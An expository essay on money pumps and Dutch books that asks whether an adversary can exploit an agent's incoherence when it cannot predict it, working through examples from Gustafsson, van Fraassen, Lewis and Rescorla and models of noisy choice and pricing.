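# Whether an adversary can exploit incoherence it cannot predict

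## Incoherence, money pumps and Dutch books

In decision theory, the study of rational choice, an agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a company, a government or a piece of software. An agent is incoherent if its preferences break the rules of rational choice or its degrees of belief break the rules of probability. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has incoherent preferences. Someone who is 60 per cent sure that it will rain tomorrow and 60 per cent sure that it won't has incoherent beliefs. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey remarked that a "cunning bettor" could take money from a person with such beliefs, whatever happened. The central claim of the large literature that grew out of this remark is that an adversary, meaning anyone who trades with the agent to profit from its incoherence, can put together deals that the agent accepts one by one and that leave it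 poorer overall. The adversary is also called an exploiter, a bookie or an arbitrageur.

Textbook money pumps and Dutch books rely on an adversary who knows where the agent's inconsistency lies. Many real agents are inconsistent at random, in places nobody has looked, or in ways that change from month to month. Whether this protects them from exploitation depends on details that the textbook versions leave out.

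### The money pump

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example of a money pump in 1955. Gustafsson (2022) tells it in *Money-Pump Arguments* as a story about a corrupt dean. A candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B, because A brings more prestige for slightly less money, and prefers B to C for the same reason. But the candidate prefers C to A, because the difference in salary is large enough to outweigh the difference in prestige. Gustafsson's dean charges $20 for each change of contract, though a fee of $1 would also work.

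| The dean offers | Why the candidate accepts | Contract in hand | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| C for A | much better pay | C | $1 |
| B for C | more prestige, slightly less pay | B | $2 |
| A for B | more prestige, slightly less pay | A | $3 |

The candidate is back where the trading began but has lost $3, and the dean can start again. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together return it to its starting point with less money. Besides the cycle, the pump requires that the candidate prefer each new contract by enough to pay something for it. An agent that never paid for anything would lose no money. Gustafsson treats it as a requirement of rationality that an agent with a strict preference would pay some amount, perhaps tiny, to get the option it prefers. The dean's fee for each trade has to stay within that amount.

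### The Dutch book

The counterpart for beliefs is the Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own probabilities but together lose it money whatever happens. The agent with 0.6 on rain and 0.6 on no rain values a ticket that pays $1 if it rains at $0.60, and a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry at the same price. The adversary sells it both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent loses $0.20 whatever the weather. If the agent had 0.4 on each instead, the adversary would buy both tickets from it for $0.80 and collect $1.

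According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, for any betting prices that violate the axioms of probability, there is a set of bets at those prices that guarantees one side a net loss. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse, that prices that obey the axioms allow no such set, at least if the number of bets is finite. Which side loses depends on who buys and who sells. An adversary who bought both tickets at $0.60 from the first agent, instead of selling them, would give it a certain profit of $0.20. The philosopher Alan Hájek uses the term "Czech book" for a set of bets that guarantees the agent a profit.

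An agent's beliefs also don't settle what it will pay for a ticket. Brian Hedden points out that the usual calculation assumes part of what it is supposed to prove. Calling $0.60 a fair price for the rain ticket puts the chance of losing the bet at 0.4, but this agent's probability for dry weather is 0.6. If it used its actual probabilities, it would weight both the $0.40 gain and the $0.60 loss by 0.6, get minus $0.12, and turn the ticket down. It would pay at most $0.50 for either ticket, and two tickets at $0.50 cost exactly the dollar they return. Whether its incoherent beliefs lose money to this book therefore depends on how it prices bets. An adversary has to find that out, and the agent's beliefs are only a clue.

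### Sure loss and expected loss

The $0.20 is a sure loss, which means the agent loses in every possible outcome once the parties place the bets and settle them. An agent that declines to bet loses nothing. An expected loss is a loss on average, with some outcomes in which the agent gains. Suppose the agent buys only the rain ticket for $0.60, and the true chance of rain is one half. The agent gains $0.40 if it rains and loses $0.60 if it stays dry, so it loses $0.10 on average.

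Anyone can verify the sure loss by adding up the tickets. The expected loss depends on a probability from outside the agent, in this case a good weather forecast. For goods and investments, a market price often serves the same purpose. Such an outside estimate of what a good or bet is worth is a benchmark value, and a claim about expected losses is only as reliable as the benchmark it uses. Gustafsson also describes a case between sure and expected loss, in which the agent swaps what it has for a lottery that returns either the same thing or the same thing minus a payment. The adversary collects the payment only some of the time but never risks a loss.

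Philosophers have mostly focused on sure losses, because a sure loss looks like the practical equivalent of a contradiction. Richard Pettigrew has constructed a kind of Dutch book against people whose beliefs do not match what they take to be the true chances. Its bets guarantee only an expected loss, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as less clear evidence of irrationality. An adversary has little reason to insist on a sure loss. Casinos profit from expected losses, and an agent that loses an average of ten cents per bet will almost certainly end up behind after enough independent bets.

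### Noisy, hidden and shifting incoherence

One reason an adversary can fail to predict an agent is noisy incoherence, which is inconsistency that comes from choices varying at random from one occasion to the next. Suppose a family orders a takeaway every Friday, choosing between the two restaurants that happen to be open. It picks curry over pizza one week, pizza over noodles on a later Friday, and noodles over curry on another. Read as preferences, these picks form a cycle, but they would have been different on another run of Fridays, so there is no stable cycle for an adversary to find.

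Hidden incoherence is a stable inconsistency whose location the adversary doesn't know. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who takes the less sugary cup whenever two cups taste the same. This person can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three because they like sweet coffee. Their preferences therefore form a cycle (one over two, two over three, three over one). The cycle is the same every morning, but a waiter could serve them for years without suspecting it.

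Shifting incoherence is inconsistency whose place or direction changes over time. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) gives the example of a democracy in which one government prefers X to Y, the next prefers Y to Z, and the one after that prefers Z to X. Each government may be consistent on its own. Over the three terms, a foreign power trading with the country encounters preferences that form a cycle, but it has to wait for elections to complete that cycle.

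Bales uses this case, along with company boards whose majority votes can go in circles, to suggest that institutions under heavy competitive pressure survive despite being exploitable in principle. Bales calls the argument handwavey, but it does suggest that this kind of exploitability often does little harm. The examples don't show whether this is because rivals can't see the cycle or because they see it but find it too expensive to exploit.

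The standard money pumps exclude most kinds of unpredictable incoherence by assumption. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, stipulate that preferences are stable, so an agent who has just swapped A for C still prefers B to C. Agents with noisy or shifting preferences don't meet this stipulation. An agent with a hidden preference cycle does, but the adversary doesn't know the cycle.

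### Why the adversary may know no more than the agent

Philosophers limit what the adversary may know. For Gustafsson, a money pump counts against an agent's preferences only if the agent knows the whole set-up in advance and the adversary doesn't rely on knowledge about what will happen that the agent lacks. Someone who bets on a football match against a person who has already seen the result will probably lose, but the loss shows that they were badly informed, not that they were irrational. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay by EJT for AI safety researchers, makes the same allowance for agents that don't know which trades they will be offered.

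The condition that the bookie know no more than the agent has critics even in the literature on Dutch books. If an agent is less than certain of some complicated logical truth, a bookie would need to know that truth to build the Dutch book, which breaks the condition. Yet the agent's beliefs are inconsistent whether or not anybody has noticed, so it is unclear why the bookie's greater knowledge of logic should excuse them. Briggs has suggested that what matters instead is whether the adversary behaves as the agent expects.

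Whichever side is right, the dispute is about rationality and doesn't settle whether an agent will lose its money. EJT and Bales both separate the claim that agents ought to satisfy the axioms from the prediction that advanced AI systems will satisfy them. Adversaries require the same distinction, because the fairness condition limits what an adversary may know, and real adversaries ignore that limit. Bales mentions that someone might get an AI system's source code, in which case the adversary might know the system's dispositions better than the system does.

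A more serious problem is that, while the condition forbids the adversary to know more than the agent, the demonstrations assume that it knows the agent's preferences or probabilities. Gustafsson's dean says "a little birdie" told him what the candidate prefers. Without that information, he would have three contracts and no idea which to offer first. Christopher Hitchcock has observed that a bookie who knows only the agent's beliefs can make book against incoherent probabilities. That is a modest requirement for a philosophical argument, but meeting it could take most of a trader's effort when facing a stranger. Bales, writing about real exploitation, says that adversaries must plausibly know the preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to do so. He adds that a flaw in an agent's preferences over some rare mineral is useless to anyone without access to the mineral. Any claim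 that an agent is or isn't safe therefore has to specify the adversary and what it knows.

The two questions also differ in whether the size of the loss matters. Burros complained in 1974 that money pumps need only cause negligible losses. Frederic Schick answered that any payment for something the agent could have kept for free is enough. That is a good answer if the aim is to show that the preferences are irrational, but someone deciding whether to let an agent handle money needs to know whether it would lose a cent or a million dollars.

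### Foresight as a defence

If the candidate knows all the dean's offers in advance, the standard pump fails because the candidate can use backward induction, predicting the last choice and then using that prediction to make the one before. At the third offer, the candidate would pay to swap B for A. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending with A and $3 poorer, while refusing it means keeping C and being $1 poorer. The candidate prefers C, so they refuse the second offer. They still accept the first, since it now leads to C for $1, which they prefer to the original contract. Trading ends there, and the candidate has not been exploited.

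Gustafsson has two replies. A persistent dean can repeat each refused offer, up to three offers in all, and backward induction then leads the candidate through the whole circle. But this reasoning makes the strong assumption that the candidate trusts their own future rationality even after choosing irrationally.

The other reply, the Upfront Money Pump, avoids that weakness. The dean first asks for $1 to let the candidate keep contract A without further offers. If the candidate refuses, he will offer a free swap of A for B, and if they refuse again, a free swap of A for C. The candidate would accept the last offer, so the middle offer is in effect a choice between B and C, and the candidate would take B. The opening offer is therefore a choice between A minus $1 and B, and the candidate pays the dollar to keep a contract they already had. Each acceptance ends the trading, so the argument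 requires the candidate to stay rational only at points that rational choices can reach. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz get the candidate to pay more than $1,000,000, given a long enough chain of offers and preferences that small price differences don't change.

Foresight doesn't protect an agent with a known and stable cycle, but it matters a good deal that the cycle is known. If the candidate instead preferred B to A, C to B and A to C, the dean would earn nothing from the same three offers. The candidate would refuse to pay, take B for free and be better off.

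An agent can also escape a money pump by changing its preferences midway. Gustafsson replies that an agent who must give up its cyclic preferences to avoid the pump has conceded the argument. This seems right as a judgement on the old preferences, but the agent has still kept its money, which is what matters for shifting incoherence.

EJT describes a further defence for agents that have no ranking at all between some options, say a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Such an agent might swap the egg for the album and then pay a dollar to swap back, though its preferences don't force it to. If it never chooses anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down, no pump of this type can exploit it, and EJT shows that following this rule never makes it act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent foresees the trades and reasons backwards from them, and that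 its strict preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z.

### The order in which to judge a case

For a particular agent, it makes sense to start with what an adversary would have to know to run a money pump or Dutch book against it, including a Dutch book against its changes of belief. If nobody has or could get that knowledge, nobody can force a sure loss. An adversary may still profit in expectation, so the next step is to estimate what it can earn without the knowledge and subtract the costs of exploitation, such as searching for the inconsistency and holding goods that the agent may never take back. All of these estimates depend on how predictable the agent is, and an impression that it looks random is a poor substitute for measuring that. The last step is to consider the effect of the losses, since the agent or the people who run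 it may repair whatever caused them, and the repair may fix only the defects that some adversary happened to find.

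## Listing what the adversary has to know

Gustafsson's corrupt dean gets his $3 only if he knows which contract the candidate holds, which way each preference runs, how much the candidate will pay to switch, and that the preferences will last until the third trade. Mistakes about some of these would cost him more than mistakes about others.

If the adversary is wrong about what the candidate holds and offers C to one who already has B, the candidate says no. If he gets the direction of the cycle wrong, the candidate turns down the first offer. Either way he loses only time. A mistake about price loses him some profit. If a candidate would pay $5, he loses the trade by charging $20 and gives up $4 on every trade by charging $1.

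A change of preferences halfway through the cycle is worse for the dean. Suppose the candidate has paid for C and then for B, and then stops caring about a full professorship. The dean keeps the $2, but the candidate keeps a contract that costs the university $500 more than the one it replaced. An adversary in the middle of a cycle has given the agent something of its own and depends on the agent to give it back.

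Christensen (1996) notes that many people have objected to Dutch book arguments on the grounds that no clever bookie both knows their degrees of belief and can force them to bet. How much a bookie would need to know depends on the Dutch book. Philosophers have worked this out most exactly for Dutch books that target how an agent changes its beliefs.

### Peter and the preacher

The conditional probability of rain given clouds is the probability of clouds and rain together, divided by the probability of clouds. An agent that gives 0.4 to clouds tomorrow and 0.3 to clouds and rain together has a conditional probability of 0.75 for rain given clouds. If it then sees clouds, learns nothing else and changes its probability of rain to 0.75, it has updated by conditionalization. An update rule is a fixed plan for how beliefs will change with each possible piece of evidence, and conditionalization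 is one example. The philosopher David Lewis found a Dutch book against agents that follow any other update rule, and Paul Teller published it in 1973.

*Laws and Symmetry* (van Fraassen 1989) gives a worked example in which a man called Peter is about to watch someone toss a die of unknown bias. The chance of an ace on each toss could be 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and Peter thinks these ten possibilities equally likely. His probability of four aces in a row is therefore 0.25333, and his probability of a fifth ace, given the first four, is about 0.87. Then a travelling preacher persuades him to give extra credence to hypotheses that explain the results well. The best explanation of a run of aces is that the die always lands on ace, so Peter now plans to raise his probability of a fifth ace to 0.9 if the first four tosses are aces.

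Before the first toss, a scheming friend sells him three bets, each at a price that Peter's current probabilities make fair.

| Bet | What it pays | Price |
|---|---|---|
| I | $10,000 if the first four tosses are aces and the fifth is not | $325.05 |
| II | $1,300 if the first four tosses are not all aces | $970.67 |
| III | $300 if the first four tosses are all aces | $76.00 |
| Total | | $1,371.72 |

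If the four tosses are not all aces, Peter collects $1,300 and is down $71.72. If they are, he collects $300, and bet I pays $10,000 unless the fifth toss is also an ace. Peter's new probability that the bet will pay is 0.1, so he willingly sells it back to his friend for $1,000. He has again received $1,300 in all and is down $71.72, and the fifth toss makes no difference to either of them.

The friend exploits Peter's mistake only through bet I. Peter buys it at a price that values "no fifth ace" at 0.1283 once four aces have appeared, and he sells it back at 0.1. Bets II and III just spread the gain so that the friend makes the same amount whether or not the aces appear.

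Howson (1993), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, gives a compact general version. Let q be the agent's probability for some evidence B, let p be its old conditional probability for A given B, and let p′ be the new probability for A that it plans to adopt on learning B. Suppose that p is larger than p′. The adversary makes up to three trades:

- It sells the agent, for p, a conditional ticket that pays $1 if A is true, with a refund if B turns out false.
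- It sells the agent, for q(p − p′), a side ticket that pays p − p′ if B is true.
- If B is true, it buys the conditional ticket back for p′.

If B is false, the agent gets its refund but loses the price of the side ticket. If B is true, it collects p − p′ from the side ticket and p′ from selling the conditional one. These add up to p, which is what it paid for the conditional ticket, so it again loses the price of the side ticket. The sure loss is therefore q(p − p′). If p′ is larger than p, the adversary reverses all the bets and earns q(p′ − p). If δ is the size of the deviation in either direction, the loss is qδ per $1 ticket. For Peter, q is 0.25333 and δ is 0.0283, so the loss on a $10,000 bet is $71.72.

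### What the friend needs to know

Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* sets out what Lewis's proof assumes the adversary knows. (A diachronic Dutch book is a Dutch book whose bets are made at different times.) The adversary knows, when it offers the early bets, whether the planned belief is higher or lower than the old conditional probability. Later, it learns which possible piece of evidence is true.

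An adversary who knows the direction of the deviation knows whether to start by selling or buying. If the friend knew only that Peter's later price would be too low, he could sell Peter a version of bet I for $1,283, with a refund if the first four tosses were not all aces, and buy it back after four aces. He would make money if the aces appeared and break even if they didn't. To guarantee a profit, he also needs some idea of the size of the deviation. Suppose he sells the original three bets expecting to pay $1,000, and Peter then asks for $1,100. The friend was right about the direction, since $1,100 is still well below $1,283, but he loses $28.28 if the four aces appear. On average he still gains about $46.

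Knowing the true evidence is less important. People can misread instruments or believe liars, and if the adversary and the agent become certain of the same falsehood, Lewis's original book can leave the agent with a profit. Rescorla repairs it by changing the last step. Whatever the two of them believe, the adversary offers to buy back a conditional ticket, with a refund if B is false, instead of buying the ticket back outright when B seems to be true. An agent convinced that B is false has no objection, since it expects the deal to be void. The agent then loses in every case, even if both parties are mistaken about the evidence. The adversary still has to know the direction of the deviation in advance.

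The adversary also has to know what the agent might learn. Lewis's argument assumes that the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another. In *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, Gallow points out that when they overlap, even an agent that conditionalizes is open to a Dutch book. Suppose a prize is behind one of three doors, and the agent will learn either that it isn't behind door 1 or that it isn't behind door 3. If the agent conditionalizes on whichever of these it learns, its probability for door 2 rises from one third to one half. An adversary can buy a $1 ticket on door 2 from the agent for 33 cents beforehand and sell it back for 50 cents afterwards. The adversary doesn't need to know which door the agent will hear about, because either piece of news raises the agent's price to 50 cents.

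### Agents that have no rule

All of these books depend on a plan that somebody could know about. Howson credits Ian Hacking with first noticing, in 1967, that the ordinary Dutch book argument doesn't rule out an unplanned change of belief. If the new beliefs obey the axioms of probability, no set of bets at the new prices guarantees a loss. To guarantee a profit, the adversary has to combine bets at the old prices with bets at the new ones, and it has to know enough about the new prices before it commits itself.

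A sensible agent can end up with a losing set of bets by accident. Gallow describes someone who is 60 per cent sure of a claim and buys a $1 ticket on it. Evidence then lowers their confidence to 40 per cent, and they pay $0.60 for a $1 ticket on the opposite. If they also paid the fair price of $0.60 for the first ticket, they have spent $1.20 on tickets that together return $1. But a bookie who knew no more than they did couldn't have counted on this, because the evidence might instead have raised their confidence, and then they wouldn't have bought the second ticket.

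Van Fraassen uses this gap to defend people who refuse to adopt a rule. Lewis thought that a rational person would know in advance what they would come to believe after any course of experience, practical limits aside. Van Fraassen asks what is wrong with someone who says they will make up their mind when the time comes and trusts themselves to do it well. He concludes from the Peter story that anyone who commits to a rule should commit to conditionalization, but that nobody has to commit to a rule. Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, defends Lewis's argument but concedes that it doesn't show that an agent must have an update rule. The proof applies to an agent whose rule is public knowledge.

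This is a good defence of such a person's rationality, but it protects their money less well. Peter might sincerely have no rule and still arrive at 0.9 every time he sees four aces. A friend who had watched him do this a few dozen times would know enough to sell him the three bets. The adversary needs a regularity in what the agent does, but the agent need not have endorsed it or even noticed it.

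Howson goes further than van Fraassen and denies that the book reveals any inconsistency even in agents that do have a rule. Someone who thinks one price fair today and another fair tomorrow has changed their mind, which is no more contradictory than believing a claim on Monday and doubting it on Tuesday. He still thinks such a person would be foolish to accept the bets, and compares doing so to advertising a willingness to bet on the same thing at two different rates. The advertisement matters to an adversary because it reveals both rates.

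An agent could also make its later beliefs unpredictable by choosing them at random. Gallow says in a footnote that an agent disposed to pick its new beliefs "at random, willy-nilly" is not vulnerable to a diachronic Dutch book. This is the clearest statement in the literature that randomness protects an incoherent agent, but it is too general.

*What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?* (Pettigrew, 2019) describes a meteorologist, Condi, who is waiting to hear whether a hurricane has hit Florida. If it has, her old conditional probability is 0.75 that it struck Panama City and 0.25 that it struck Pensacola. One update rule that Pettigrew considers would let her move to either 0.7 or 0.8 for Panama City, without settling which. An adversary that sold her a conditional ticket on Panama City for 75 cents might buy it back for 70 cents or have to pay 80, so it has no sure profit.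 If she instead chose at random between 0.6 and 0.7, the adversary still couldn't predict her price, but it would make at least five cents whenever the hurricane hit Florida, because both prices are below 75 cents.

Catonini and Lanzani (2022), in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, report a general theorem of this kind, which Pettigrew proved in 2023. An agent is open to a Dutch book if and only if its current probabilities are not a weighted average of the probabilities it might have later. They note an exception when some of the evidence rules out some possibilities. Random updating therefore prevents a sure loss only if the later price can fall on either side of the old one, so it does not protect an agent that always overreacts.

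### When the adversary misreads the agent

Dutch books against update rules require the adversary to know how the agent responds to evidence. A related book, against an agent that distrusts its own future beliefs, also requires the adversary to know what the agent believes at the later date. Van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that rational people obey a principle called Reflection: given that your probability for a claim tomorrow will be 0.6, your probability for it today should be 0.6 as well. He constructed a diachronic Dutch book against anyone who violates it.

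The principle has odd consequences. Howson imagines someone who is certain of a claim and suspects that a developing brain lesion will soon make them doubt it. It would be strange for this person to start doubting the claim today, yet the book works against them. In a milder case, a patient is 90 per cent sure of a claim today, and would be just as sure today even on the assumption that they will be only 60 per cent sure tomorrow. The adversary sells them, for $0.90, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, and refunds the price unless tomorrow's probability turns out to be 0.6. If it does, the adversary buys the ticket back for $0.60.

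Rescorla objects that the adversary can carry out this strategy only if it recognises the patient's later state of mind, and people can be wrong about each other's degrees of belief, and about their own. If the patient wakes up 60 per cent sure but the adversary thinks they are still 90 per cent sure, the adversary doesn't buy the ticket back. The patient then wins $0.10 if the claim is true, so the loss isn't sure. He proves that once the possible outcomes include such mistakes, an agent that obeys the probability axioms and conditionalizes is immune to sure loss even if it violates Reflection.

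This seems right about sure loss, but the patient can still expect to lose money. If 90 per cent is a good estimate of the chance that the claim is true, a ticket that the adversary forgets to buy back costs it nothing on average. An adversary that overlooks one such morning in ten, at random, therefore makes an average of 27 cents per relevant morning instead of 30. Some agents are also nearly impossible to misread. Skyrms describes an agent that acts as a bookie and posts its fair prices publicly, as a market maker or a pricing algorithm does. An adversary can read that agent's current beliefs from its prices, but may still have to guess what it will believe tomorrow.

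### Profit without a prediction

Peter might see the Dutch book coming and refuse the three early bets. The philosopher Patrick Maher raised this objection against diachronic Dutch books in general. Skyrms replies that the adversary can wait. Suppose the adversary starts with the same probabilities as Peter and updates by conditionalizing. If the evidence appears, it buys a ticket at Peter's new price, which is δ below what it thinks the ticket is worth. By Peter's original probabilities, refusing the early bets and waiting costs him qδ on average, exactly as much as the sure loss. If the adversary adds a tiny premium to each deal, Peter even prefers the sure loss, because it involves more deals and so more premiums.

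In Peter's case, the friend waits for four aces and then pays $1,000 for a bet that is worth $1,283 by the original probabilities. The aces appear in about one round in four, and he makes an average of $283 in those rounds, or $71.72 per round overall. The early bets make the profit certain without changing this average. Without them, the friend no longer needs to predict anything, because Peter has already named his price when they trade.

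This matters for an agent whose price really is unpredictable. Suppose Peter has no plan, and after four aces he is equally likely to price "no fifth ace" at 0.100 or at 0.157. The first price is about as far below 0.1283 as the second is above it, and his choice has nothing to do with how the die will land. Van Fraassen doesn't consider this variation. The figures below are new calculations from his model, and they assume that Peter's original probabilities are right. In each row the friend has already sold Peter the three early bets.

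| What the friend does after four aces | Average profit per round | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Buys bet I back at whatever price Peter asks | −$0.48 | −$498.28 |
| Buys it back only if Peter asks for $1,000 | $35.86 | −$8,928.28 |
| Buys it back at $1,000, or sells Peter a second bet at $1,570 | $72.20 | −$17,358.28 |

A friend who has committed to buying the bet back gains $71.72 in 87 per cent of rounds and loses $498.28 in the rest. His average result is close to zero, and exactly zero if the high price is 0.1566, so Peter's randomness is a complete defence against this adversary.

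Peter's randomness is only half a defence if the friend can see the price and decline. The friend then makes $283 on average whenever the price is low, and when it is high he keeps his existing position, which is fair by the original probabilities. If he is also willing to sell when Peter overpays, Peter loses slightly more on average than he did under the preacher's predictable rule, because 0.157 is slightly further from 0.1283 than 0.100 is.

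The friend now carries real risk, though. He could reduce it by skipping the early bets and trading only after four aces, which limits his worst loss to $8,430 and leaves his average gain at $72.20 a round. Even then, his results have a standard deviation of about $1,690 a round. He would need roughly 2,200 independent rounds to be about 98 per cent sure of coming out ahead, and he wouldn't trade in three quarters of them. An adversary with little money or patience might reasonably leave Peter alone.

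All of this depends on the benchmark, here the probability of 0.1283 for "no fifth ace" after four aces. If the true probability were 0.09, a friend who only bought, at 0.100, would lose about $13 per round. An error in the benchmark matters less for the friend who trades in both directions. Any benchmark between 0.100 and 0.157 leads him to the same trades, and the error cancels out of his average because he buys and sells equally often.

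Catonini and Lanzani prove a more general result. They study agents that conditionalize correctly but are wrong about how likely each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis. An example is someone who treats two reports as independent when both came from the same source. Such an agent is safe from sure losses unless it believes in hypotheses that the evidence rules out, but it will still accept sets of bets that lose money on average whichever hypothesis is true. The adversary must know how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis to construct these bets, but it doesn't need to know which hypothesis is true. Its knowledge can be imperfect, as long as its error is small enough compared with its disagreement with the agent.

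An adversary that trades only with the agent therefore needs to predict something about the agent's later prices to make a sure profit. To make an expected profit, it needs to see a price before it trades and have a sound benchmark to judge that price by. If the benchmark is a market price at which it can also trade, it can profit without risk. A friend who buys from Peter at $1,000 and sells to someone else at $1,283 makes $283 however the die lands. The same may be possible when an agent chooses randomly between goods, but it is harder because the agent may not quote prices at all.

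### How good a guess has to be

Sometimes an adversary must act before it sees the agent's later price. It may have to sign both halves of a deal in advance, or the agent may refuse to trade later with anyone who didn't trade earlier. The adversary's profit then depends on how well it guesses. Suppose the later price will differ from the agent's old conditional price by δ, up or down, and the adversary guesses the direction correctly with probability r. It places the early bets that suit its guess and commits to completing the trade.

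If the guess is right, the adversary earns qδ for certain, as in Lewis's book. If the guess is wrong, it still earns qδ when the evidence fails to appear, because the side ticket doesn't pay out. When the evidence does appear, it loses 2δ on the round trip, less the qδ it has already collected. Since the evidence appears with probability q, a wrong guess costs it qδ on average. Putting the two cases together, with the agent's original probabilities as the benchmark, its expected profit is

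rqδ − (1 − r)qδ = (2r − 1)qδ.

With Peter's figures, and deviations of equal size in both directions, an adversary that guesses the direction by tossing a coin earns nothing on average. One that is right 60 per cent of the time earns $14.34 per round, and one that is right 75 per cent of the time earns $35.86. An adversary with no foresight that can see the price before trading also earns $35.86 if it buys only when the price is low. If it trades in both directions, it earns $71.72, the same as an adversary that predicts the direction perfectly.

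The formula also shows that randomness alone doesn't bring r down to one half. If Peter's price is low seven times out of ten, with no pattern in the order, an adversary that always guesses "low" has an r of 0.7 and earns 40 per cent of what it would make with perfect foresight. To protect itself against a committed adversary, an agent must be as likely to err in one direction as in the other, given everything the adversary has observed. An agent whose deviations change direction over time may err equally often in each direction over a year and still be easy to predict in any given week.

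Few adversaries will know r or δ when they start. Catonini and Lanzani don't think this protects the agent much. They argue that a bookmaker who doesn't know the agent's beliefs could still find a Dutch book by trial and error, offering bets and seeing which ones the agent takes. They add that in a financial market the agent might pick a losing combination of assets without any adversary involved.

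## Random choices: what can be earned without predicting them

Peter's friend could profit from random prices because Peter named each price before they traded. An agent that chooses randomly between goods may name no prices, and it has no cycle for an adversary to find. Suppose such an agent owns a red mug, and an adversary owns a blue mug of equal value. Each time the adversary offers to swap mugs for a $1 fee, the agent has a 50% chance of accepting.

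The adversary earns an average of $0.50 per offer. It doesn't need to predict any particular answer, because a refusal costs it nothing and an accepted swap leaves it with a mug as good as the one it gave away. After 100 offers it has $50 on average, with a standard deviation of $5. The adversary never risks a loss, but a profit is not quite certain, since the chance that it has earned nothing after ten offers is about one in a thousand.

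The income continues only because the agent chooses afresh each time. If it instead made a permanent mistake and always valued the blue mug at $1.50 more than the red, it would pay $1 to swap red for blue and then refuse to pay anything to swap back. However many mugs there are, an agent with fixed valuations can pay, in total, no more than the difference between its valuations of the mug it ends up with and the mug it started with. An agent whose errors change with every offer has no such limit, so in this respect random errors are more dangerous than permanent ones.

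### The best fee

Most agents are less likely to accept a swap when the fee is higher. A common way to model this is to let the probability of acceptance fall with the fee f along a logistic curve:

probability of acceptance = 1/(1 + exp(f/s)).

Here s is the size of the noise, in dollars. The curve describes an agent that adds a random error to its valuation of each mug, subtracts the fee from the new one, and picks the mug with the higher result. It accepts a free swap half the time whatever s is. If s is $1, it accepts a $1 fee 27 per cent of the time and a $3 fee 5 per cent of the time. If s is $10, it accepts a $1 fee 48 per cent of the time, so it behaves almost like the first agent.

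The adversary's average income per offer is the fee multiplied by the probability of acceptance. Writing x for f/s, this is

income per offer = s · x/(1 + exp(x)).

A higher fee brings in more per swap but makes swaps rarer. Income peaks where its derivative with respect to x is zero, which happens when (x − 1)exp(x) = 1, or x ≈ 1.278. The best fee is therefore about 1.28s. The agent accepts it about 22 per cent of the time, so the adversary earns about 0.28s per offer.

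When s is $1, the adversary charges $1.28 and earns 28 cents per offer on average. When s is $10, it charges $12.78 and earns $2.78. Its income rises in proportion to the noise, and an agent with no noise pays nothing, so in this setting noise causes the agent's losses and doesn't protect it.

The adversary can find the best fee without knowing s in advance. The agent accepts that fee 22 per cent of the time for every value of s, so the adversary can raise its fee when the agent accepts more often than that and lower it when the agent accepts less often. The fee doesn't have to be exact, since half the best fee still earns 79 per cent of the maximum and double the best fee earns 66 per cent.

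The exact figures depend on the logistic curve, which real agents may not follow. But an adversary can earn something from any agent that sometimes pays a positive fee to swap one good for another of equal value, as long as the agent keeps doing so. The adversary does need to know that the goods are equally valuable. If it is wrong about that while the same two mugs go back and forth, at worst it ends up with the less valuable mug.

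### What confused buyers pay

*Equilibrium with product differentiation* (Perloff and Salop, 1984) presents an economic model of a similar situation, in which buyers choose between several sellers. Each buyer needs exactly one unit of a good and values each seller's version differently, with a random component that is independent across sellers and buyers. The sellers have the same production cost and set their prices without knowing these valuations. Each buyer then picks the version with the largest value minus price.

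The random component may reflect real differences in taste, or it may reflect what Perloff and Salop call spurious differentiation, where buyers see differences that don't exist. In their example, someone takes one brand of aspirin for a mild headache and another for a severe one, and concludes that the first brand is better. Aspirin relieved about 80 per cent of headaches in the figures they cite. At that rate, a person who tries two identical brands once each has a 32 per cent chance of finding that one works and the other doesn't.

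Sellers can charge more than their costs because of this noise, although none of them can predict which version a given buyer will favour. A seller that raises its price by a cent loses only the buyers who favoured it by less than a cent. Without noise, it would lose all its buyers, and competition would push prices down to cost. With a lot of noise, few buyers are that close to indifferent. Perloff and Salop show that multiplying every random component by some number multiplies the mark-up, the gap between price and production cost, by the same number. The mug example has the same proportionality.

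If the errors have the distribution that produces the logistic curve above, the mark-up with n sellers is s · n/(n − 1). With two sellers, each charges 2s above cost. This is more than the adversary's best fee of 1.28s because the agent with the mug could keep it for free, whereas this buyer's only alternative is another seller who also charges a mark-up. As more sellers enter, the mark-up falls towards s but stays above it.

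Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms*, derived the mark-up for many other kinds of noise. They regard Gaussian noise, the bell curve, as a natural benchmark because many small influences on a buyer's judgement add up to roughly that shape. The relative mark-ups in the table below come from their paper. The dollar figures are new calculations from the model's formula, for noise with a standard deviation of $1.

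| Number of sellers | Gaussian noise, relative to ten sellers | Gaussian noise, in dollars | Uniform noise, relative to ten sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | $0.65 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.61 | $0.40 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | $0.31 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | $0.26 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.35 | $0.23 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.32 | $0.21 | 0.00001 |

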